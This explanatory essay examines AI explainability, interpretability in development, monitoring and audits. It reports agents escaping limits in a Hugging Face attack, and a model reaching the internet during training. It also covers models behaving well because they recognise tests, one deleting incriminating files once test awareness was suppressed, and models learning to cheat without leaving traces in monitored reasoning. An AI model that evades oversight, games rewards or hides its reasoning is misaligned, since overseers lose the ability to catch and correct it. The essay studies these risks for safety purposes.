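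Blackman reviewed the published arguments about whether medical AI must be explainable and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every unexplained tool. This distinction is sensible because a radiologist who reads the same scan as the model can catch some of its mistakes, and a hospital can measure how often the two disagree. Tested reliability is a strong argument for a narrow tool in stable conditions, but a much weaker one for an agent that works for hours on varied tasks with nobody checking each step.

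### Stronger models as explainers

Explaining a large model by hand would take far too long. A person who spent one minute labelling each of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Language models already do some of this labelling, and one wrote the Texas label on Neuronpedia. If models write better explanations as they improve, building more capable models may be the quickest way to understand current ones.

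Researchers can check a label without trusting the model that wrote it. They show the label to a second model, ask it to predict which words in a new text will activate the feature, and compare its predictions with the feature's actual activity. This tests whether the label describes when the feature is active. To learn what the feature does to the output, researchers still have to steer the model.

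Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that models can't provide a full explanation of LLMs. Cheng claims that a model cannot fully explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. If a larger model explains a smaller one, somebody must then explain the larger one, and so on forever. People working with the model cannot complete the explanation either, Cheng adds, because the human brain cannot fully explain itself.

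None of these objections is very strong. Gödel's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about arithmetic, and it does not stop a model from correctly reporting that a feature responds to Texas. The endless chain is a problem only if people cannot check the larger model's explanations. If suppressing the feature removes Texas from the answer, they do not need to know how the larger model arrived at the label.

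A more serious problem is that people can verify a sample of labels but not 30 million, and a rare error may be the one that matters. An explaining model that is scored on its explanations may also learn to produce explanations that score well rather than true ones. The Hugging Face attack makes this more than a remote possibility.

A model strong enough to explain a dangerous system could be dangerous itself, and developers would then be relying on explanations from a model they had no independent reason to trust. The plan to use models to explain other models works if they become useful for this well before they become that dangerous. In that case, developers should use current models for explanation now rather than postpone the work.

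### Cheng's argument that the valuable part cannot be explained

Cheng's main argument is more ambitious. It is meant to prove that the most valuable abilities of a language model are exactly the ones that nobody can fully explain:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on every input.
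3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into IF-THEN rules for a computer to apply. The systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Cheng concludes that rules can capture only what expert systems already did, and not whatever makes language models better.

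Cheng's argument changes the meaning of "expert system" between steps 3 and 4. History shows that every rule set people wrote by hand is weaker than a language model. Cheng needs this to be true of every rule set people could read, and the handwritten ones are only a small part of those. The argument also has to be limited to readable rule sets, because a language model runs on a computer as a finite list of arithmetic instructions, which is a rule set exactly as capable as the model. The failure of expert systems is therefore very little evidence about how readable the best possible rule set could be.

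Cheng partly explains that failure with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell. This explains the interviews well, but a researcher who examines a network does not rely on what anyone can tell. When Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59, it found a method that Claude had not mentioned when asked how it got the answer.

Cheng's deeper reason for thinking that rules must fail is that language, logic and even mathematical formulas are discrete, so they can only approximate continuous dependence, as mosaic tiles approximate an oil painting. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cuts up oxen with extraordinary skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. But a few lines of differential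 equations describe how all the planets continuously pull on one another, and their approximate solutions are accurate enough to land a spacecraft on Mars. An explanation therefore does not have to be a list of discrete rules, and an approximation can be very good.

Step 2 also sets the standard too high. A meteorologist can explain why a hurricane turned north without being able to predict the weather everywhere. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than its model must fail on some inputs, but such an explanation may still be right about the input in question. Rudin argued that it is hard to know which inputs the explanation gets wrong.

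Even if every step were sound, the argument would prove only that no readable set of rules covers all of a model's behaviour. The uncovered part need not be the valuable part, since it could consist largely of errors and quirks. The chess program that beat Kasparov is a counterexample, because its strength came from a search procedure that its programmers could read and explain.

The more modest claim that people will probably never have a complete and readable account of a large language model is still plausible, and few explainability researchers need to deny it. Cheng credits research on features and circuits with scientific and safety value, and says interpretability research should narrow the most dangerous blind spots and build local understanding of causes.

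For safety, Cheng would rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as permissions and physical isolation, because a sufficiently intelligent model could learn to appear aligned. Kapoor similarly says that a model is only as powerful as the interfaces people give it. Both are right that these limits do not require understanding the model. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack got past such limits, and knowing what a model is inclined to do matters most when the limits fail.

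### Unnecessary or only premature

People who favour building first have different views on explanation. LeCun thinks it is premature to demand it. In his post attacking Rahimi's talk, he also wrote that the field needs to understand its methods better, and he urged Rahimi to work on the theory himself. LeCun was then helping to organise a workshop to interest mathematicians in deep learning. Kapoor thinks a model need not be explained before it is used, though he would keep explanation as one tool among several. Cheng thinks a complete explanation is impossible, so waiting for one would be pointless.

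People who think explanation is unnecessary can reasonably leave it to whoever finds it interesting, but those who think it is premature need others to be working on it, or it will not exist when it is needed. Potts makes this point about colleagues who prefer to "wait and see", saying that in their place he would hope somebody else was taking the contrary position.

LeCun said that theorists take up a complicated phenomenon when it becomes important in practice. Large language models have plainly become important in practice since 2017, which makes his argument a weaker reason to put off explaining them now than it was then.

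## The case for making explainability part of model development

Supporters of integration want developers to work on explanation and capability together instead of putting one first. In *XAI meets LLMs*, a survey of 35 papers, Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2024) called on researchers to value interpretability as much as functional advances. They wanted developers to make explainability an integral part of development from the design stage instead of treating it as a "nice-to-have" feature. They also wanted simpler explanations, because current ones are often too complex for non-specialists.

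Cambria and colleagues do not specify whether "equally" means equal money, equal staff or an equal say in whether to release a model, and they say little about how a developer would carry out their proposal. But there is a good practical reason for it, because some explanations depend on things a developer can only do early. Nobody can compare a model with its earlier versions if the developer did not save them, or trace a fault to a set of documents if nobody recorded what the model was trained on. How much integration can achieve, and whether it is safe, depends on the stage of development.

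### Choosing the data and the architecture

A model learns most of its behaviour from its training text, so integrating explainability into development begins with recording what text the model trained on and when. Researchers can then use data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without those examples and see what changes, but this takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

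Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wants developers to trace bad behaviour to particular parts of a model and particular sets of training data, much as programmers trace an error to a line of code. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, admits in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that developers can't really do this yet. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it on different data and hope that this fixes the problem.

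The order of training data can matter as well as its content. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that giving a model a simple task early in training is "poison" at larger scale, because the model gets locked into simple solutions. She encountered this problem as a student training networks on social media posts, where the natural plan was to start with more regular text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and move on to informal text later. A list of the most influential documents would not reveal this kind of problem.

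The next choice is the architecture, which developers can't easily change once they have paid for training. One interpretable design is the concept bottleneck, in which a network first scores its input on concepts that people can name and then computes its answer from those scores alone. Cambria and colleagues describe LaBo, an image classifier of this type. GPT-3 writes factual sentences about each category, another model scores how well each sentence fits the picture, and the classifier uses the scores to choose a category. If it mistakes one bird for another, a person can look up which sentences contributed to the error.

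LaBo partly avoids Sutton's objection to building human knowledge into AI, since a language model proposes the concepts. Its developers claimed that it performed at least as well as a simple opaque classifier. But an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, while a language model has to continue text on any subject, so it would need a much longer list of concepts. A few developers have still built similar language models. Most developers start from an existing opaque design, so they have to integrate explainability mainly in the later stages of development.

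### Following a model through training

Saphra thinks most interpretability researchers study models too late. They examine a finished network to find out how it works, whereas she wants to know why it came to work that way. She compares the field to biology, where an organism can be understood only through its evolution.

Her best example comes from networks that classify images. These often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as pictures of cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better. The neurons were vestigial, like an inherited organ that an animal no longer uses. But a researcher who found a cat neuron in a finished network would probably conclude that the network needed it to recognise cats.

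Experiments on the finished network only partly solve this problem. If a researcher switches off a neuron and the model gets worse at French, the neuron may be part of how the model produces French, or it may just interact with many other parts. Training history gives further evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a clear case of this. An induction head is a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pettigrew" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Pettigrew" the next time it reaches "Mrs". Researchers who studied 34 models found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens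 (words or pieces of words) of training. Induction heads formed at the same point, and the benefit that a model got from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4.

Kendiukhov compares studying finished models to an autopsy, and hopes that developers will learn to spot the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it develops. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can still repair a finished model before they release it. The induction head is a simple mechanism with an easily measured effect, and deception would be much harder to recognise in an early form. The induction head example therefore shows that the method can work, but not that it would detect the most serious faults early.

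A structure and a behaviour can also appear together because something else caused both. To check for this, Saphra trains the same model several times from different random starting points and sees whether the two still appear together. Outsiders can rarely do this with large models. She says companies seldom share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and that access to more than one training run is rarer still.

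The company that trains a model is often the only one able to study how it developed, which is a strong argument for making explainability part of development. Outsiders have recently gained some access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors that may receive checkpoints and training data. Researchers at one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approved of the four choices but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised evaluators.

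### Explaining what an update changed

Developers change a model many times after its first training, and any change can have side effects. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that researchers should explain the change itself, since an explanation of the new version alone can't show which of its features are new. They write *B*(*M*) for a model's score on some behaviour, and say that the behaviour has shifted when

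|*B*(*M*_after) − *B*(*M*_before)| > ε,

where ε is the smallest change that matters for the purpose.

In their made-up example, a medical chatbot should tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help. The original version does so 85% of the time, and further training on medical facts raises this to 90%. When the developers then prompt it to reason step by step, the figure drops to 20%. If ε is 10 percentage points, only the second change counts as a shift. Feature attribution on the latest version might show that words such as "mild" and "wait" carry a lot of weight, but they may have done so all along. Comparing it with an earlier version could show that weight had moved to these words from "chest pain" and "shortness of breath".

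Besides a comparison, Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for a placebo control, to check that the difference does not also appear after unrelated training, and for an experiment showing that altering the supposed cause alters the behaviour. They also want developers to use checkpoints to find out when the shift began, and to keep the data and settings behind every claim so that an auditor can check it. No current method meets all these requirements, but developers could adopt several now, which would make it much harder to mistake ordinary drift for the effect of an update.

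Developers could also ask the model what changed. In earlier experiments, researchers trained a model to show a chosen behaviour and then trained it to describe that behaviour, so they already knew the answer. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the more useful case, in which fine-tuning has unintended side effects. Developers would have to check the model's description against its behaviour, since models can describe themselves inaccurately.

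### Using internal signals during training

During training, a developer can use a model's internal activity either to flag suspicious behavior or to calculate the reward. Anthropic has done the former. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). An automated system then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used the features to flag suspicious ones.

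In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used internal activity to calculate the reward. They aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A strong model with web search can check every claim in a long answer, but this is expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of answers and trained probes to predict its verdicts from the internal activity of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a much smaller model. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores help determine the reward. Scoring them this way cost about 90 times less than using Gemini.

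The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when the probes were running and each correction was the best of 32 attempts. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even without the new training, the probes and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 30%. The experiment is good evidence that internal signals can improve a model's answers, but a large part of the improvement came from monitoring rather than training.

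An internal signal may also measure something other than what researchers think. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), researchers used the rewards from training to decide which activity a sparse autoencoder should learn from. The resulting features appeared to separate good reasoning from bad, but control tests showed that they mostly tracked whether the model had produced a complete, well-formed answer. A simple analysis of the words separated the two groups with a score of 0.75 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who rewarded those features would probably have taught the model to write complete answers, whether or not they were right.

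### Auditing a model before release

The best-documented use of a model's internals in a release audit is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Anthropic used 100 test scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

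Anthropic first compared the model with an earlier checkpoint and listed the features whose activity had increased most. On the honeypots, the one at the top was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic also exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and Anthropic replaced the new model's scores with

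new + α × (new − old).

When α is 0, this is the new model, and when α is 1, every difference from the old model is twice as large. The exaggerated model's outputs identified the tests as tests more often and sometimes earlier, which suggests that the new model was more aware of tests than the old one.

Anthropic then suppressed features and other patterns of activity that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. In every case the model mentioned tests less often, and in some cases it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 of the 100 scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features never caused misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the network. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one pattern suppressed, it deleted them. The model's awareness of a test may therefore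 affect its behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test.

These results are less alarming than they may seem. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without suppression. In separate tests about financial crimes, suppression caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic adjusted the strength of the suppression by trial and error, and admits that the suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning as well as its awareness of tests. When Anthropic looked at 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier checkpoint, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

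Even so, the audit gave Anthropic a rough idea of how much its behaviour tests overstated the model's good behaviour, which the tests themselves could not provide. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests and recommended that they audit models' internals as a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

Anthropic has continued to audit its models in this way. In February 2026 it repeated the comparison between versions, and the experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In April, Anthropic found that suppressing awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in other recent models. The audit had become routine by then, but Anthropic still released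 the model despite the worse result, and published the finding at the same time.

The need for such audits is growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a detailed critique of a later release audit, points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

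An audit of a model's internals might also help developers follow up a vague suspicion. Ho writes that OpenAI's expert testers felt something was "off" about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release. He thinks good debugging tools might have turned this feeling into a specific finding. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have delayed the release and run more tests for sycophancy without any new tools.

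### Monitoring after release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, inside the company and after release. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the monitoring works. Probes on the model's internal activity come first, presumably because they take little enough compute to run all the time. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and actions. If necessary, an AI investigator reads the whole transcript and decides whether to call a person.

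The documented successes come from before models were released. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about that attack when it built the system, so this was not a very demanding test. A better test came in September 2026, when a model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, because the system's other layers also read the model's reasoning and actions.

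Monitoring is also where explanations that non-specialists can follow matter most. Someone who has a few minutes to decide whether to stop a training run can't study a diagram of features. They need a short account of what the model did, what evidence triggered the alarm and how often such alarms are false. A hospital or bank deciding whether to switch off a tool needs the same, and its staff will usually know less about neural networks than the people at OpenAI.

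### When developers train on the explanation

The main objection to integration is that an explanation may stop being faithful once a developer trains the model to make it look good. Suppose that a model earns a task score *T*, and that a monitor reads its chain of thought and produces a suspicion score *S*. The developer sets the reward to

*R* = *T* − λ*S*,

where λ determines how heavily suspicion counts. An honest attempt at a hard programming task might score 0.6 on average, while cheating scores 1. If λ is 2 and the monitor gives a suspicion score of 1 to any open mention of cheating, a model that cheats openly gets 1 − 2 = −1, and an honest one gets 0.6. That is what the developer wanted. But a model that cheats and writes nothing suspicious gets 1, the highest reward of the three. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it will tend to produce silent cheating if the model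 ever stumbles on it. Raising λ doesn't help, because the silent cheat never pays the penalty.

In experiments in 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The penalty prevented some of the cheating, but the model also learned to cheat without writing down its intention. The monitor, which had been the developers' easiest way of noticing cheating, then missed it.

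OpenAI has since tried to keep monitoring separate from training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation OpenAI thinks companies should produce before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI stated that its automated graders, the models whose scores determine the reward, do not have access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Monitors can still read it and alert people, but their findings are not used to calculate the reward.

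This separation is easy to break by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, concerns a case in which OpenAI's graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. Limited, accidental exposure may therefore do little damage, but deliberate and sustained pressure was unsafe in the 2025 experiments.

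The objection also applies to internal signals, though perhaps less strongly, because a model can easily change what it writes but may have to use its representation of a fact to answer well. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by altering the activity that the probes measured. They also kept the probes simple, which leaves fewer ways for a probe to learn something irrelevant. The model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy represented as true, but in their experiment a web search could reveal this. A developer who rewarded a model for showing no internal signs of deception would have no equivalent check.

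### Where to integrate and where to separate

Making explainability part of development carries little risk when it means keeping records of training data, saving checkpoints, choosing a more readable architecture or studying how an update changed a model, because none of these steps rewards the model for appearing to have good reasons. Developers also cannot take these steps afterwards, so the case for making them routine is very strong.

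Developers should read a model's chains of thought during training, before release and afterwards, but keep them out of the reward. The same applies to internal signs of deception or test awareness, for the reason Amodei gave when he warned against training a model on the results of a scan. Rewards based on internal signals are easier to justify for qualities such as factual accuracy, where people can check a sample of the results by other means.

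Audits should be a condition of release, but a company that retrains a model whenever an audit finds a fault, and releases the first version that passes, is also selecting for models that pass audits. This selection pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, which may adjust a model many thousands of times, but it grows with each attempt. A sensible precaution is to withhold some probes and scenarios from the people who train the model and use them only for the final release decision, as researchers do with test data.

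If the chain of thought is kept separate from training, a developer who reads in it that a model is cheating can't simply penalise the thought. They have to find what rewarded the cheating, such as a programming task whose tests accept a fake solution, and fix that. This takes longer, but it removes the reason for the cheating and keeps the chain of thought useful for finding the next problem.

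## Whether explainability and performance trade off

DARPA's graph showed a trade-off between performance and explainability that nobody had measured. Several teams have since built language models whose workings people can partly read, and some have compared them with ordinary models. Making a model readable may lower its test scores, or the developer may keep the scores by using more computing power (compute). Understanding models may make up for some of these losses if it helps researchers build better ones.

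### Tables and pictures

For data in tables, readable models often cost nothing in accuracy. A generalised additive model takes the linear model of a patient's risk and replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

*y* = *a₀* + *f₁*(*x₁*) + *f₂*(*x₂*) + …

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a model to pneumonia records that gives each input its own curve, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see where the risk begins to climb. The model predicted deaths about as well as a random forest, which combines so many decision trees that nobody can follow it. Rudin's three rules for predicting reoffending are a similar case. This is easy with tables because each column already means something to people, such as age or blood pressure, and the model only has to combine the columns.

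In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that image classifiers with a concept bottleneck had often done worse than black boxes. They built LaBo, the bird classifier that uses GPT-3's sentences, to close this gap. Across 11 datasets, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than an opaque classifier when both had seen one example of each category, and about as accurate when they had seen more. Its lead with one example probably came from the facts GPT-3 supplied about each category. The opaque classifier was only a linear probe, so the result does not show that LaBo matches the best image models.

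### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Building a concept bottleneck into a language model requires someone to label text with concepts. Choosing a narrow subject is one way to make this manageable. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) presents a model that writes proteins as strings of letters and includes a layer of named concepts. A person can set a concept for the whole protein, and the model still writes it piece by piece.

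*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to ordinary text. An earlier text classifier of this type could not generate text and needed GPT-4 to label the concepts, which is expensive on a large dataset. The newer models can generate text, and they handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 samples without GPT-4's labels.

The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from a company called Guide Labs. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), explains how it works. An automated system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine". During training, the model learned to rebuild its final internal activity *h* as a sum of three parts:

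*h* ≈ *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* combines the labelled concepts, *u* combines concepts that the model found for itself and that have no labels, and ε is whatever is left over. The model then scores each possible next word *y* by multiplying this sum by a list of numbers *w*(*y*) that belongs to the word:

score(*y*) = *k*·*w*(*y*) + *u*·*w*(*y*) + ε·*w*(*y*)

Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to one part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

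The calculation is exact only for the last step. An ordinary opaque network below that step determines that "Risk and Danger" applies, and the sum does not explain how. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the web page that introduced the report, accordingly describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model".

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The claim about causal effect is mostly wrong, since the concepts are terms in the sum that produces each word. But a concept may carry information that its label does not mention. Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the words each concept promotes fit its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5, so the labels are fairly accurate but imprecise.

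The leftover part ε is the clearest evidence of a trade-off. When Guide Labs removed it to force every prediction through the concepts, performance fell so much that the company put it back. In the final model, concepts, including those without labels, account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score.

### What Steerling loses

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below is recalculated from the same scores without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

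| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

In its release post, *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs emphasised that the model beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average with less compute. Without the maths benchmark GSM8K, however, Steerling's average is lower than both. Steerling scored only 14.0 on GSM8K until Guide Labs gave it a second stage of training with much more mathematics, which raised the score to 44.4. The lead therefore reflects the training data more than the readable design.

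The technical report also claims that Steerling outperforms models trained on comparable budgets. LLaDA is an exception, scoring 10 points higher than Steerling with about the same budget as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. It is also the closest to Steerling in design, since both are diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in a block of text instead of writing strictly from left to right.

The whole 10 points cannot fairly be attributed to the concepts. Guide Labs found that it had hidden too much of the text later in training, and as a result Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second stage of training repaired this, but the episode shows another disadvantage of an unusual design, that its developers have no established settings to copy.

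A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concepts. Guide Labs did this with much smaller models, using the same data for each pair, and reported that the readable models had "the same slope and a small constant gap", meaning that both kinds improved with compute at the same rate. But the fitted slopes differed. For left-to-right models, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. If both trends continued, the readable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

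The technical report gives a more believable explanation. When the base model has 10 million parameters, the added concept layer makes up about 89% of the total, so the smallest readable models are unusually weak and the trend looks too steep. In Steerling the layer is only about 4% of the total. This difference is a good reason to think the relative performance penalty shrinks with size, but it also makes the small models a poor guide to the remaining gap. Steerling's own loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

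Guide Labs compared the full-size model with other companies' models, not with an otherwise identical one that had no concepts. Its claim of a small, fixed loss in performance is plausible, but no such comparison has confirmed it at 8 billion parameters. The company ran all these tests itself, and no outside group seems to have repeated them.

Guide Labs trained a version of the model to respond when a person turns a concept up, and this part of the design appears to have little effect on performance. None of five benchmark scores changed by more than 1.6 points.

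### Networks with most of the wiring removed

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took a more radical approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They tried to make the whole computation readable by cutting most of the connections between parts of the network. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

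They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron in the model became active at either kind of mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, but performance collapsed when they disabled the circuit alone.

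Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Researchers could also use them to find faults. One model set the number of closing brackets for a list by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

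Sparse models are more readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Better software and training methods could reduce this gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never approach the efficiency of ordinary models or match the abilities of the strongest ones.

When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to read. However, they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they closely studied only three circuits, choosing ones that looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights and found that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

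Comparing Steerling with the sparse models suggests that the loss in performance depends on how much of the computation people want to read. Steerling makes the last step readable and may lose little performance. The sparse models make nearly every step of a simple task readable, but they lose more performance than any commercial developer would accept.

Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing between explainability and performance by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text and used the links to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A developer could use this method to study a narrow subject such as deception and keep the more efficient ordinary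 model for everything else. But researchers would have to check that the sparse model faithfully represented the ordinary one.

### The monitorability tax

Explanation can also add to the cost of each run of a model. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post about how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed three kinds of test. Researchers can change something in the model's situation and see whether the monitor detects the effect, ask the monitor how the model reached a solution, or ask it whether the answer has some property, such as cheating on a software test.

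Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, and get similar ability with more readable reasoning. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax".

Some made-up numbers show how the tax works. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 40 billion needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well:

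large model: 2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 400 trillion operations

small model: 2 × 40 billion × 8,000 = 640 trillion operations

The tax is 640/400 − 1, or 60%. If the small model needed only 4,000 tokens, it would use less compute than the large one and there would be no tax. On the hardest problems, the small model might not match the large one however long it reasoned.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same phrase differently, for the improvement a developer gives up by not training on the chain of thought. In its experiments, a small amount of such training made the model more capable and better behaved, so a developer who avoids it entirely gives up a short-term gain to keep the monitor useful.

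OpenAI has since released test data and code so that other developers can report how monitorable their models are, although some of the tests use private data. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### The Complexity Gap theorem

The costs so far come from experiments, and better engineering might reduce them. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looked for limits that no engineering can remove. He treats a model *f* and an explanation *g* as functions that turn inputs into outputs, and measures the complexity *K* of each as the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The Complexity Gap theorem states that

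if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the type of computer. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that *g* agreed with *f* on every input. Then the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so the shortest program for *f* could not be longer than that, which contradicts the assumption that *f* was more complex.

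The theorem is satisfied if an explanation disagrees with the model on a single input, so it is too weak to establish the trade-off between explainability and capability that Cheng takes from it. For example, a program might correctly say whether any whole number is odd or even, except for one arbitrary number of 1,000 digits. The shortest version of this program has to contain those digits. The explanation "it checks whether the last digit is even" is far shorter, and it is wrong only for that one number, which nobody is likely to enter.

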